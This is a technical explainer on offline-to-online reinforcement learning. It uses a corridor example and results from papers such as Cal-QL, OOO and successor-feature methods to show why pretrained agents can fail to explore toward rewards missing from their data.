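The pretrained agent goes left, except that 10 per cent of its moves are uniformly random, a common way to add exploration. Half of the random moves go right, so it steps right with probability 0.05 and left with probability 0.95. Finding the chance that it reaches +10 before −3 is the classic gambler's ruin problem.

Let u(i) be the chance of success when the agent is i cells from the left end. The next step leads to i + 1 with probability 0.05 and to i − 1 with probability 0.95, so

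u(i) = 0.05 u(i + 1) + 0.95 u(i − 1)

Rearranging this shows that each increase, u(i + 1) − u(i), is 0.95/0.05 = 19 times the one before it. The chances start at u(0) = 0 and must add up to u(13) = 1 at the right end. The agent starts three cells from the left end, so its chance is

u(3) = (19³ − 1) / (19¹³ − 1) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻¹³

At a thousand episodes a second, the agent would need about 194 years on average to find the reward. When it fails, it also typically stays close to the start. In a million episodes it would reach +4 about eight times and probably never reach +5, because each further cell takes about 19 times as many episodes to reach.

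An untrained agent that moves left or right with equal probability succeeds in 3/13 of its episodes, or 23 per cent, so it needs about four episodes to succeed once. The table shows how quickly the chance of success falls between these two cases.

| Share of random moves | Probability of stepping right | Chance of reaching +10 in one episode |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 23% |
| 80% | 0.40 | 1.2% |
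| 50% | 0.25 | 1 in 61,000 |
| 20% | 0.10 | 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 10% | 0.05 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 5% | 0.025 | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

The untrained agent has an advantage only while it moves at random. Ten times out of thirteen, its first episode ends at −3 with a reward of 1. If it learns quickly from that, it may acquire the same habit as the pretrained agent without any offline data.

The advantage also depends on the corridor being small. A random walker's distance from its start grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so it needs about 10,000 steps to get 100 cells away. If any step to the left ended the episode, a random agent would reach +10 once in 1,024 episodes, and a reward 50 cells away about once in 10¹⁵. Random exploration works even less well for a walking robot, because random joint movements hardly carry it anywhere.

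*Cal-QL* (Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in its tests of fine-tuning methods. In four tasks, a simulated four-legged robot has to cross a maze and receives a reward only near the goal. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method for learning by acting, scored 0 out of 100 on all four when it started from scratch. Five of the pretrained methods ended above 90 on at least one maze, but their data already contained routes towards the goal. If the data had led elsewhere, the pretrained agents would have walked competently to the wrong place, and the agent trained from scratch would still have been unable to walk.

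### How the habit gets stronger

The calculation above assumes that the agent keeps making the same share of random moves, but in practice its spread of actions often narrows. Pretraining narrows it first, because copying a behaviour policy that always went left teaches the agent to put nearly all its probability on left. Online learning can then narrow it further, even when every value estimate is correct.

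Suppose the agent steps right from cell 0 by chance and then walks back to the left end. It collects its reward of 1 on the fifth step, for a return of 0.95⁴ = 0.81, when going straight left would have earned 0.90. It learns, accurately, that the step right lowered its return by 0.09, and two steps right and back would lower it more. Every trip right that stops short of +10 is evidence against going right, and only a tenth consecutive step right would overturn it. Removing pessimism would not change this, because the agent is not underestimating anything it has seen.

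IQL then uses these lessons to update its policy. Suppose 5 per cent of the agent's new steps from cell 0 go right. With β = 10, which Kostrikov and colleagues used in their mazes, each of those steps gets a weight of about exp(−0.87) = 0.42, while each step to the left gets a weight of about 1. A policy fitted to these weighted examples steps right only 2.1 per cent of the time. If the agent explores by sampling from its own policy, its next batch of data will contain fewer steps to the right, and the next update will shrink their share again. If the same happened in every cell, a single round would make the agent more than 6,000 times less likely to discover the +10.

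Most fine-tuning methods also keep the offline data in the training mix, which in the corridor adds 300 more examples of going left. But existing methods fail severely if they simply drop this data, according to *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (2024). The paper distinguishes between unlearning, an early drop in performance that the agent may recover from, and forgetting, which destroys the pretrained skills so thoroughly that recovery becomes almost impossible. Forgetting would remove the corridor agent's habit of going left, but in a large maze it would leave the agent little better than an untrained one.

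Even after an agent finds a new reward, it may learn from it slowly, because long training can reduce a network's ability to learn from new experience. This problem is called loss of plasticity, and it can involve neurons that stop responding to any input. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*, add that a strong starting point can bias later training towards the pretrained solution even when the network still has spare capacity. They cite earlier research for both effects and measure neither. If an agent reached +10 once, it would have ten useful records among thousands of others, and a network that adapts slowly could take a long time to learn from them. Some researchers reset parts of the network for this reason.

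### A smooth start without exploration

Cal-QL addresses a different problem, which CQL shows at the start of fine-tuning. Nakamoto and colleagues compared CQL, IQL, TD3+BC and AWAC on a task in which a simulated robot arm picks up and places an object with a distracting object nearby. All four began the online phase with about half the maximum score. Three then improved slowly, while CQL's performance collapsed before recovering. As it recovered, CQL's Q-values, which had been far too low, jumped to roughly their true range.

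In the corridor, values that are too low can cause a collapse. Suppose CQL's penalty makes the agent estimate the value of stepping left from cell 0 as 0.20 instead of 0.90. The penalty applies only in recorded cells, so the estimate for cell +1 need not be low. The agent steps right by chance and updates the value of that step to near its true value of 0.81. Stepping right then looks about four times as good as stepping left, so the policy abandons the better route.

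Nakamoto and colleagues therefore require the estimates to be calibrated. The average estimated value of the policy's actions must be at least V^μ(s), the true value of some reference policy μ. They use the behaviour policy as the reference, because its value is easy to calculate from the recorded returns. In the part of CQL's objective that pushes values down, they replace Q(s, a) with

max(Q(s, a), V^μ(s))

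When an estimate is above V^μ(s), Cal-QL pushes it down as CQL does. Once the estimate falls below V^μ(s), the maximum equals V^μ(s), which does not depend on the network, so the pushing stops. In cell 0 of the corridor, V^μ is 0.90, so the estimate for left stays near 0.90 and a step to the right, valued at 0.81, no longer looks like an improvement.

Calibration mattered most when the data were narrow. Nakamoto and colleagues made a dataset in which a scripted controller always took the robot from one starting point to one goal in a medium-sized maze. CQL's performance fell when fine-tuning began and never recovered, whereas Cal-QL's did not fall. With varied data the two methods performed about the same, because the values were already high enough that Cal-QL's rule hardly ever applied.

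Across 11 tasks, the average score rose from 44 to 90 for Cal-QL, from 42 to 71 for CQL, and from 50 to 69 for IQL. O3F, which deliberately tries actions with optimistic estimates, went from 44 to 45. In all of these tasks the goal was the same before and after pretraining, which Nakamoto and colleagues name as a limitation, so the results don't show that exploration is useless. They added no exploration mechanism to Cal-QL, which did not need one to reach a goal already shown in the data.

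The theory also allows for an agent that never explores. Nakamoto and colleagues bound the total regret, which is the return that the agent loses over K episodes by not following the best policy. The bound is the smaller of two quantities. One grows with a measure of how badly the data cover the best policy, which in the corridor is very badly indeed. The other contains the term

K × (V* − V^μ)

where V* is the value of the best policy. In the corridor, that is K × (6.30 − 0.90), or 5.40 per episode, which is what an agent loses if it walks left for ever. Calibration could even reduce exploration a little. In a corridor this small, an agent whose learned preference for left collapsed might wander about and find +10 by accident, and Cal-QL prevents the collapse.

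### Shrinking support and the case for caution

Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe the narrowing in terms of behavioural support, the set of actions that make up more than a small share of the data in a given state. In the corridor, the support in cell 0 is "left", and in cells 1 to 9 it is empty. They argue that support can shrink when a model learns to imitate its data and again during online fine-tuning, making good but rare actions increasingly hard to recover. They illustrate this with a schematic drawing rather than measurements, and the evidence they cite for shrinkage during fine-tuning comes from language models. The corridor arithmetic supports the general idea, since a moderate cut in the share of random moves makes discovery far less likely.

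One proposal is that offline training should aim for a policy that can still improve. The policy would keep some probability on actions whose value is uncertain, and use its memory of the results to correct itself if they turned out badly. This approach treats the value of an action missing from the data as unknown, whereas CQL's penalty treats the action much like a bad one.

Ni and colleagues also present the opposing view, that caution should come first. Value estimates for unseen actions are unreliable, and a robot or medical system needs to behave predictably from the first day it is deployed. In Fujimoto and Gu's tests, even cautious offline policies varied a good deal from one episode to the next, while agents trained online did not. A policy with a good average score can therefore still do very badly in some episodes. Ni and colleagues accept that some caution may be necessary. They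 also acknowledge that overestimation returns once designers relax it, and that preventing this without going back to pessimism is a central difficulty for their programme.

Experiments so far do not consistently favour either side. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained agents with and without Cal-QL's penalty on robot-hand, kitchen, maze and locomotion tasks, keeping everything else the same. The penalty helped on some tasks and hurt on others, and its effect sometimes depended on whether the offline data stayed in the training mix. They conclude that designers should monitor during training whether the pretrained knowledge still helps, and adjust how much they rely on it. This seems sensible, but if an agent has never been near +10, its designer has no poor results to notice.

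Much of the disagreement is about how many episodes remain and how harmful a mistake would be. Ni and colleagues recommend trying an uncertain action when the expected benefit of learning its outcome exceeds the expected loss. Suppose the corridor agent assigns probability p to a reward of 10 at +10, and otherwise expects nothing there. With one episode left, it should walk right only if p is above 14 per cent. With 100 episodes left, it can return to the left end after one failed trip, so the trip is worthwhile even if p is as low as 0.17 per cent.

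The 100 recorded walks would look the same if the right end held a penalty of 1,000. If the agent thought that penalty and the reward of 10 were equally likely, it would need at least 117 episodes ahead of it for the trip to be worthwhile. The medical treatments that Levine and colleagues describe are a similar case, because one harmful trial can do more damage than many later improvements make up for, whereas a simulated robot can fail a million times with little harm.

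## What happens in experiments when the goal is cut out of the data?

In 2023, Mark and colleagues directly tested what happens when goals are missing from the offline data. They first built a small demonstration in which the agent knows the goal but not the best way to reach it. Then they removed the goals from three larger datasets and had several methods search for them online.

### The long way round a wall

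In the demonstration, an agent moves a point around a plane and earns a reward of 1 for reaching an apple. It starts near (0, 0.5), and the apple is at (1, 0.15). A wall at x = 0.5 stands between them, from y = 0.1 to y = 1.2. Each action changes each coordinate by at most 0.035, so going under the wall takes at least 29 steps and going over it takes at least 50. The offline data contain 100 noisy trajectories that go over the wall.

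Mark and colleagues pretrained an IQL agent on these trajectories and fine-tuned it online. It explored only the area around the recorded route and kept taking the long way to the apple. This is a milder form of the corridor problem, because the agent already finds the reward and misses only a shorter path to it. With a discount factor of 0.99, the short route is worth 0.75 and the long one 0.61, but as in the corridor, a partial detour only lengthens the trip.

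They then gave the agent a bonus for actions it had seldom tried. The bonus is divided by the square root of the number of tries, and they had to weight it heavily because the agent already had a reliable way to earn its reward. At their weight of 5, the bonus for an action still matches the apple's reward after about 25 tries. The agent explored widely across the plane and sometimes reached the apple from below, but never by the best path.

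The policy trained with the exploration bonus was worse than plain IQL's, because continuing to explore earned more reward than going to the apple. Mark and colleagues also trained a second policy pessimistically, without the bonus, on everything the agent had collected, and this policy found the short route. They call the two-policy method OOO, for offline-to-online-to-offline, and describe the wall task as "somewhat exaggerated".

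### Three datasets with the goal removed

The larger tests use D4RL, a public collection of offline datasets used in many papers in the field. Mark and colleagues changed three of its datasets but not the environments.

The first experiment uses the large maze for the simulated four-legged robot, or ant. The original data come from walks between random starting points and random goals. Mark and colleagues deleted every state within 2.5 units of the test goal, an area slightly larger than the goal's grid cell. The ant earns a reward only at the goal, so the remaining data should contain no reward. IQL would then weight all recorded actions equally, and its pretraining would amount to copying walks to random places.

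In the second experiment, the agent steers a point through the same large maze. Mark and colleagues deleted the data within 1.5 units of the goal and around two unrelated places, in the top-left and bottom-left of the maze. The extra gaps are decoys, because an agent that looks for unfamiliar places has three to investigate and only one contains the reward.

For the third, they used expert demonstrations of a simulated hand that picks up a hammer and drives in a nail, and cut each demonstration to its first 20 steps. In most of the shortened demonstrations, the hand has just begun to grasp the hammer and has not lifted it. None gets as far as hitting the nail.

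The table gives the scores after 500,000 online steps, or 1.5 million for the ant maze. Each is an average of five runs, with its standard error. D4RL scales its scores so that a random policy gets about 0 and a reference expert 100.

| Method | Bonus for new states | Ant maze | Point maze | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | No | 0 | 127 ± 6.5 | 6 ± 5.6 |
| Cal-QL | No | 0 | −2 | 17 ± 7.1 |
| PEX | No | 29 ± 9.3 | −2 | 6 ± 3.6 |
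| TD3 with bonus | Yes | 0 | 233 ± 5.8 | 13 ± 5.3 |
| OOO on Cal-QL | Yes | 0 | 33 ± 18.6 | 41 ± 23.9 |
| OOO on IQL | Yes | 21 ± 7.2 | 217 ± 6.5 | 104 ± 12.4 |

PEX keeps one policy from pretraining, fine-tunes another online, and combines the two as it acts. The TD3 agent had no pretraining. Mark and colleagues loaded the offline data into its memory, and it learned from that data while it acted.

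The hammer result is the most striking, because OOO on IQL reached expert level from recordings that stop before the hammer leaves the table. No method without a bonus scored above 17. But the hammer task's goal is less hidden than this suggests, because the standard task also gives partial rewards for lifting the hammer and driving the nail part of the way. An agent that reaches the next stage by chance therefore gets some sign of progress, whereas the ant gets none.

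Cal-QL did much worse without the goal in its data. In Nakamoto and colleagues' tests, where the data included the goal, it improved more than CQL or IQL. With the goal removed, it scored 0 in the ant maze and −2 in the point maze, even though Mark and colleagues used an improved version that also keeps the values of randomly chosen actions from falling too low. That version scored close to the maximum on the standard kitchen and robot-hand tasks.

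### What the scores leave unexplained

The table shows that a pretrained agent can succeed without a bonus. PEX, which uses none, had the highest score in the ant maze, and Mark and colleagues don't discuss why. Its lead over OOO is smaller than the uncertainty in the two scores, but both scores are clearly above zero.

One possible explanation is that the ant's main difficulty is walking, and PEX protects a policy that can already walk while a second policy changes. But PEX did worse than a random policy in the point maze, and it scored between 0 and 6 on the standard robot-hand tasks, whose data do contain successes. On the standard kitchen tasks it scored 41, 77 and 91, and IQL scored 48 on the task where PEX scored 91. The scores alone don't explain why PEX's results vary so much from task to task.

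IQL's 127 in the point maze is also surprising, because IQL had no bonus and no data near the goal. The size and position of the gap probably explain it. Suppose the corridor data held walks from 0 to +8, with the last two cells cut out. An agent that copies these walks, with 10 per cent of its moves random, reaches +8 almost every time. If it then steps left or right with equal probability in the two cells where it has nothing to copy, it needs about eight more steps on average to reach +10. The original corridor agent, with the same share of random moves, had almost no chance of reaching the goal, because its data led the other way.

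The datasets of Mark and colleagues resemble this easier corridor because recorded walks surround the missing region or lead up to it. Their mazes therefore test whether an agent can cross a short gap, which is much easier than going in a direction that no recorded walk takes.

That makes the ant's zeros harder to explain, since the gap there is also small. Unlike the point, the ant has to keep its balance at every step. Its network also takes its position in the maze as input, so coordinates that never occur in the data might disrupt its walking.

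Some agents that scored zero may still have reached the goal during training. In the ant maze, Mark and colleagues also evaluated the IQL agent that explored for OOO with an exploration bonus, and it could not solve the task. The second policy, trained afterwards on the data this agent had collected, sometimes could. Since the offline data contained no reward, the exploring agent must have reached the goal at least occasionally but failed to learn to reach it reliably. Its bonus grew during training instead of fading, which made this harder.

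TD3 probably got zero in the ant maze because of bad learning as well as bad exploration. When Mark and colleagues trained the second policy with TD3 instead of IQL on the same data, its value estimates exploded and it learned nothing useful. In the point maze, where control is simple, TD3 beat every pretrained agent, although its lead over OOO on IQL is not clearly larger than the noise.

An agent can miss a distant reward just as completely without pretraining. Mark and colleagues also ran RLPD, a method for learning efficiently online, on two locomotion tasks with sparse rewards and no offline data. It scored 0 on both after a million steps. With a bonus, it succeeded 18 per cent of the time on the first task and 37 per cent on the second. With OOO, it succeeded 48 and 98 per cent of the time.

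OOO on IQL averaged 114 on the three missing-goal tasks, against 82 for TD3 with a bonus and 44 for plain IQL. Mark and colleagues say it "substantially outperforms" the other methods, which is true on average. However, it was clearly the best on only one task, and the point maze, with its scores above 200, dominates the averages. The method also needed some adjustment. Mark and colleagues used a bonus weight of 10 in the mazes and 0.5 for the hammer, and trained the second policy more often on steps that earned a reward. They found the heavier bonus and the extra training necessary for these tasks.

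### Practising goals on the other side of the table

Yang and colleagues ran the corresponding test for agents that are told the goal. They pretrained agents on two tasks, pushing a box and picking it up, using recordings in which the box starts and ends on the right side of a table. The agents then practised with starting points and goals on both sides, but could not reuse the offline data.

All the agents practised with the same online method, which learns values and uses goal relabelling. To add variety, Yang and colleagues replaced 30 per cent of the actions with random ones and added noise to the rest. The agents did not have to discover a reward, because each is given the box's target position and can learn something about reaching the left side even from a push that ends in the wrong place.

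Most pretrained agents learned faster than one that started from random weights, and the GOAT agent learned fastest. The exception was GCSL, which copies relabelled trajectories without giving the better ones more weight. It learned about as slowly as the agent with random weights, even though before any practice it already succeeded on 49 per cent of the pushing goals and 36 per cent of the picking goals, averaged over both sides of the table.

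Yang and colleagues suspect that the value network is what transfers to online learning, and GCSL does not train one. GCSL would therefore have started online learning with a partly correct policy and meaningless value estimates, and bad estimates can quickly spoil a policy that depends on them. This would also explain why GOAT, which uses extra measures to improve its value estimates, did so well.

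But a value network was not enough, because CQL has one and also improved slowly. MARVIL, which copies actions in proportion to their advantage, improved slowly too. CQL's pessimism may have slowed it, because almost everything on the left side of the table is unfamiliar. On picking, CQL already succeeded 86 per cent of the time before practice and had little left to gain, but on pushing it began at 51 per cent.

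In a second version of the test, each agent practised with the same algorithm that had pretrained it. GOAT again did best among the copying methods, but all of them learned more slowly than agents that switched to the value-based method. So when an agent is told its goal, the choice of online algorithm matters as well as the starting point.

### Why standard benchmarks rarely show the failure

Few published fine-tuning scores are as low as the zeros in the ant maze, mainly because the offline data usually already contains the test goal. Researchers usually collect that data by sending a competent agent all over the environment.

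*D4RL*'s ant mazes are a typical example. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) says the data came from a trained walking policy following waypoints that a planner chose through the maze. Each dataset holds a million steps. Nakamoto and colleagues say the ant heads for random goals in the "diverse" versions, and for chosen places that need not be the test goal in the "play" versions. Even so, most of these datasets score above 10 out of 100. Since a run can earn a reward of at most 1, roughly one recorded run in ten, or more, reaches the goal in those datasets.

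The newer OGBench datasets cover their mazes at least as well. A noisy expert walks towards one random goal after another for 1,000 steps at a time, and its recordings densely cover the corridors, according to *Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Projective Quasimetric Planning* (2025). The short trajectories used to test stitching also cover them densely. *Learning Multiple Timescales for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses these datasets, along with an "explore" version that has poor behaviour but high coverage. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* describes the data for D4RL's simulated hand as 25 human demonstrations plus runs of a behaviour-cloned policy.

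A few good recorded trajectories can be enough to remove the exploration problem. *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (Andres, Schäfer and colleagues, 2023) tested this on grid worlds in which the agent earns a reward only for finishing the whole task. In one of them it must move a ball, uncover a key under a box, open a door with the key, put the key down and pick up another ball, all within 288 steps. Random moves will almost never complete these steps in order. With as few as two trajectories to imitate, an agent that otherwise learned nothing could learn an optimal policy by the end of its online training. A dataset in which one run in ten succeeds gives an agent far more help than two trajectories do.

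The second reason is that on many benchmark datasets, the rewards in the data hardly affect the result. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents with five offline methods, including CQL and IQL. They replaced every reward with zero for some agents, with a random number between 0 and 1 for others, and with the negative of the true reward for others. On many datasets the agents still performed well, and a few did better than agents trained with the true rewards.

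One example is a simulated one-legged robot that should hop forwards without falling over. Its recordings stop when it falls, so the long ones mostly show good hopping. A pessimistic agent avoids anything the data don't cover, including what follows a fall, so it learns to keep hopping even without a reward for hopping.

Li and colleagues show that a sufficiently pessimistic method behaves as if it were solving a constrained problem:

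maximise V_r̃(π), subject to V_c(π) ≤ 0

r̃ is the reward in the data, whether or not it is correct, and V_r̃(π) is the return of policy π under that reward. The cost c is 1 for any state-action pair that never occurs in the data and 0 otherwise, so the constraint limits the policy to pairs that do occur. The reward affects only the choice among policies that meet this constraint. If all of those policies are good, a wrong reward does no harm.

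In the corridor, the only policy that stays inside the data walks left. A pessimistic agent would follow it even if the reward at the left end were −1 instead of 1, because every other step leaves the data. Avoiding those steps makes the agent tolerate wrong rewards and also keeps it from finding the +10. Li and colleagues' guarantee of good behaviour assumes that the data cover the best policy, and the corridor data do not.

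They also propose a way to measure how far a dataset does the work by itself. Train the method with zero, random and negated rewards, and take the worst of the three results, J_worst. With J* as the best achievable return, the score is

J* / (J* − J_worst)

If the best return is 100 and the worst of the wrong rewards yields a return of 75, the score is 4. The score is infinite when the worst of the wrong rewards also yields the best return, as happened on two of the expert datasets.

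Agents trained with wrong rewards did not always do well. Every recording of the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, lasts 1,000 steps, so a recording's length does not indicate its quality, and agents with wrong rewards mostly did no better than the behaviour they copied. Agents also needed the true rewards on datasets that mix many behaviours, because they could stay inside the data by behaving well or badly. CQL with wrong rewards failed almost completely on a two-legged walking robot.

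*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) reports the same pattern for a method that copies recorded actions in proportion to their advantage. It compares true rewards with two uninformative substitutes on 17 D4RL tasks. One substitute gives every step the dataset's average reward, and the other gives every step zero. These are five of the tasks, with the return of a random policy for comparison.

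| Task and data | True rewards | Average reward everywhere | Zero everywhere | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping robot, medium quality | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 | 18 |
| Half-cheetah, expert | 468 | 511 | 493 | −286 |
| Merging traffic, random | 160 | 85 | 86 | 117 |
| Small point maze | 104 | 57 | 55 | 50 |
| Medium point maze | 135 | 31 | 35 | 45 |

With zero reward everywhere, their method reduces to plain behaviour cloning, so its good scores on the first two tasks come from the recorded behaviour. In the mazes, the recorded point travels to random places, so copying it doesn't take the agent to any particular place. Shin and colleagues kept five of the 17 tasks as suitable for testing whether an agent has learned the right reward. These include both mazes in the table, and the point maze whose data Mark and colleagues cut belongs to the same family.

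Both studies of wrong rewards train offline only, so they do not show how the agents would behave if they continued learning online. But they do give a reason to doubt that a high starting score means an agent is pursuing reward. If imitation alone produces that score, the agent may know very little about which outcomes are rewarded, and it has no need to look for better ones in the benchmark.

### Since 2023

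The missing-goal scores, the GOAT test and the reward experiments all date from 2023, and methods have improved a good deal since. A brief search of 2025 and 2026 papers found none that deliberately removes the goal from a dataset and then fine-tunes an agent online, though it may have missed some.

Shin, Chae and colleagues (2026) report the closest recent result in *Flow Matching with Injected Noise for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*. It resembles the wall task but uses an unmodified benchmark. They fine-tuned an agent on OGBench's giant ant maze with flow Q-learning (FQL), whose policy is a generative network that can represent several different actions in the same state. During its first 100,000 online steps, the agent stayed mostly near the start and reached the goal only by the upper route, which is the main successful route in the data.

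OGBench's data covers its corridors densely, but a dataset can contain every corridor and still have most of its successful trips to one goal take the same path. An agent that follows successful trips will then use only that path, even though it has plenty of data from the rest of the maze.

Shin and colleagues' remedy, FINO, adds noise during pretraining so that the policy learns a wider range of actions than the data contain. In the giant maze, its score rose from 14 to 79 during fine-tuning, while FQL's rose from 16 to 71. ReBRAC, a refinement of TD3+BC, rose from 35 to 96 without this remedy, so narrow exploration was evidently not the only thing limiting FQL. Cal-QL ended at 0 there, although it averaged 89 across six of D4RL's ant mazes. The giant maze data included the goal, so a method can score 0 even when the goal has not been removed.

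Li and colleagues illustrate critic-free pretraining on a sixteen-cell grid where most offline trajectories end in the bad outcome. This experiment doesn't test whether the agent would find the good ending on its own, because they supply near-optimal data in the online phase to see how well the value estimates recover.

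## What if the data visit the place but never show its reward?

The search for lost keys is easier than the corridor problem because the recordings include visits to the rewarded place and lack only the reward.

Suppose the corridor agent's data contain 200 walks from cell 0, half ending at cell −3 and half at cell +10, with no rewards recorded. An agent that copies these walks turns right in about half its episodes, so it finds the reward of 10 after two episodes on average. With only leftward walks, its chance was 1.6 × 10⁻¹³ per episode. The data now contain every step to the right end, so the agent only has to learn the reward at each end. This can still take a while in a larger environment. If the walks lead to fifty places and one of them holds a reward, an agent that checks a new place in each episode needs about 25 episodes on average.

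After finding the reward, the agent must also relearn its values. An ordinary Q-value combines the reward and the route to it in one number, so a new reward can make the old values wrong throughout the state space.

### Splitting the reward from the route

Successor features keep the two apart. A feature is a number that describes one aspect of a step, such as whether it ends at −3. Write the features of a step as a list φ, and suppose that the reward is a weighted sum of them:

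r = φ · w

The successor features ψ(s, a) are the discounted sum of the features that the agent will collect after taking action a in state s. Since the reward is a weighted sum at every step, the discounted total is too:

Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w

The agent learns ψ with the same backward recursion as Q-values, but with φ in place of the reward, so the data need not contain any rewards. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) introduced this form, which generalises Peter Dayan's 1993 idea of counting the expected future visits to each state.

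In the corridor, let the first feature be 1 for a step that arrives at −3 and the second be 1 for a step that arrives at +10. Each is 0 otherwise. The table compares two reward functions, one that rewards arriving only at the left end and one that rewards arriving at either end.

| First step from cell 0, then straight on | ψ | Q if w = (1, 0) | Q if w = (1, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | (0.90, 0) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
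| Right | (0, 0.63) | 0 | 6.30 |

An agent that estimates w as (1, 0) goes left. If it reaches +10 once and receives a reward of 10, it can re-estimate w by linear regression on the steps it has taken and get (1, 10). It then turns right in the next episode, with ψ unchanged. An ordinary Q-learner would first have to propagate that reward back through ten steps.

### Where the split breaks down

Suppose the new reward is at cell +5 instead. Both features are 0 there, so every choice of w predicts a reward of 0, and more experience won't improve the fit. The reward lies outside the span of the features, meaning that no weighted sum of them produces it. Using one feature per cell would fix this in the corridor, though it would mean learning fourteen weights instead of two. It wouldn't work for a robot, whose positions are continuous and can't be listed one by one. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement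 Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) shows that some guarantees still hold for rewards outside the span. They presumably help when the features can nearly express the new reward, but here even the best approximation is off by 10.

The other weakness is that ψ depends on what the agent does later. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* (2022) defines ψ for one particular policy, and a new w only re-evaluates that policy. For example, if an agent has learned ψ perfectly for the policy "always go left", ψ(0, right) is (0.81, 0), because the agent walks back after stepping right from cell 0. With w = (1, 10), that step is still worth 0.81, against 0.90 for going left. The new weights change the agent's choice only in cell 9, where one step reaches the reward. The agent would have to relearn ψ for the improved policy to correct cell 8, and each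 further round would correct one more cell, reaching cell 0 in the tenth.

Generalised policy improvement reduces this problem by keeping several old policies and, in each state, taking the action with the highest value under any of them. *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (2018) gives the guarantee that the combined policy earns at least as much as the best of the old ones, from every state. A corridor agent that has kept one policy for each end therefore turns right as soon as it knows w, but an agent whose old policies all go left gains very little.

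### A goal that moves between rooms

IQL can fail to adapt when the reward changes, even on a small grid. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Ensemble Successor Representations for Task Generalization in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, used four rooms of four by four cells. IQL and a plain successor method both learned the correct values and route from offline data with one goal. After the goal moved, IQL failed to learn the new values during fine-tuning, while the successor method learned them in a few steps. The evidence is a set of value maps for one pair of goals, with no success rates, so it doesn't show how often IQL fails.

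They then used a simulated four-legged robot that had to switch from rolling to walking, and compared four offline datasets. Two came from agents that had finished training, one expert and one mediocre. The other two contained everything such agents did during training. The plain successor method did better with the training histories, both after pretraining and after fine-tuning, even though the history of an agent that becomes expert includes a lot of poor behavior. This is probably because ψ can be accurate only for actions in the data.

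Their own method, ESR-O2O, trains several copies of ψ from different random starting points and chooses actions using the lowest of the resulting value estimates. It was tested on two robot-arm tasks where the online goal reversed the offline one. When the goal changed from closing a drawer to opening it, ESR-O2O's average return after fine-tuning was 2,278, against 812 for PEX and 396 for PROTO, another fine-tuning method. When it changed from opening a window to closing it, the returns were 2,910, 572 and 175 respectively, though ESR-O2O's varied by about 1,450 between runs. With only two copies of ψ, the networks struggled to learn anything useful online, while performance was stable with six or more. Fine-tuning was still weakest after training on narrow expert data.

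Wang and colleagues also bound the error in the fine-tuned values:

|Q* − Q| ≤ ‖w‖∞ × ‖ψ* − ψ̂‖₁ + ‖ψ̂‖∞ × ‖w − ŵ‖₁

Here ψ* belongs to the best policy for the new reward, ψ̂ is the pretrained version, and ŵ is the estimate of w. The subscript 1 means the sum of the absolute entries, and ∞ means the largest absolute entry. Online experience shrinks the second term. For the always-left agent with perfect weights, the second term is zero, but the first is 10 × (0.81 + 0.63) = 14.4. The actual error for a step right is 5.49.

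They also argue that the first term shrinks as the agent learns the environment's dynamics. That holds only if ψ* and ψ̂ describe the same policy. The always-left agent's error is 5.49 even with perfect knowledge of the corridor's dynamics. ESR-O2O probably avoids this error because it computes Q-values with a trainable network on top of ψ̂, which keeps learning online, rather than with a fixed weighted sum.

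### A policy for every reward

Newer methods address the problem of old policies during pretraining. They train one network on reward-free data to produce the best policy for the reward φ · w, and that policy's successor features ψ(s, w), for any weights w. Researchers call such a network a behaviour foundation model. In the usual test, the agent receives a set of states with their rewards, fits w, and acts immediately. If nobody can supply those rewards in advance, the agent has to collect them itself.

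Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models*, have the agent do this by treating the choice of w as a bet. At every step their method, OpTI-BFM, picks the weights w′ that maximise

ψ(s, w′) · ŵ + β √(ψ(s, w′)ᵀ V⁻¹ ψ(s, w′))

where ŵ is the current estimate from the rewards seen so far. The matrix V adds up φφᵀ over the agent's steps, plus a small constant on the diagonal, so it records how often the agent has met each feature. The first term favours policies that look good now. The second favours policies that would meet features about which the agent has little evidence.

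In the corridor, with the constant set to 1 and one choice per episode, the second term for going left is β × 0.90 / √(1 + n) after n visits to the left end. For the unvisited right end it is β × 0.63. With β = 10, the agent goes left twice, then turns right in the third episode and finds the reward of 10. With β = 1, it never turns right, because going left is always worth at least 0.90 and going right is worth only 0.63. β has to reflect how large the undiscovered reward might be, which the agent cannot learn from its data.

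Rupf and colleagues tested OpTI-BFM on three simulated bodies with four tasks each. Within five episodes, or 5,000 steps, it matched a reference agent that had fitted its weights to 50,000 labelled samples. LoLA, a method from *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) that searches for a good policy without using the link between features and rewards, improved more slowly. Rupf and colleagues also prove that, with perfect successor features and a reward that is a linear combination of the features, the total shortfall over n episodes grows no faster than about d√n, where d is the number of features, so the average shortfall per episode goes to zero.

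The benchmark favors the method, though, because its offline data came from agents built to explore, and some tasks, such as running, reward the agent at almost every step. The only difficulty is then working out which reward applies. The method also needs adjusting if rewards change later. When a walking robot's target speed changed after 10,000 steps, the standard version adapted slowly, and giving older observations less weight helped it track the target better.

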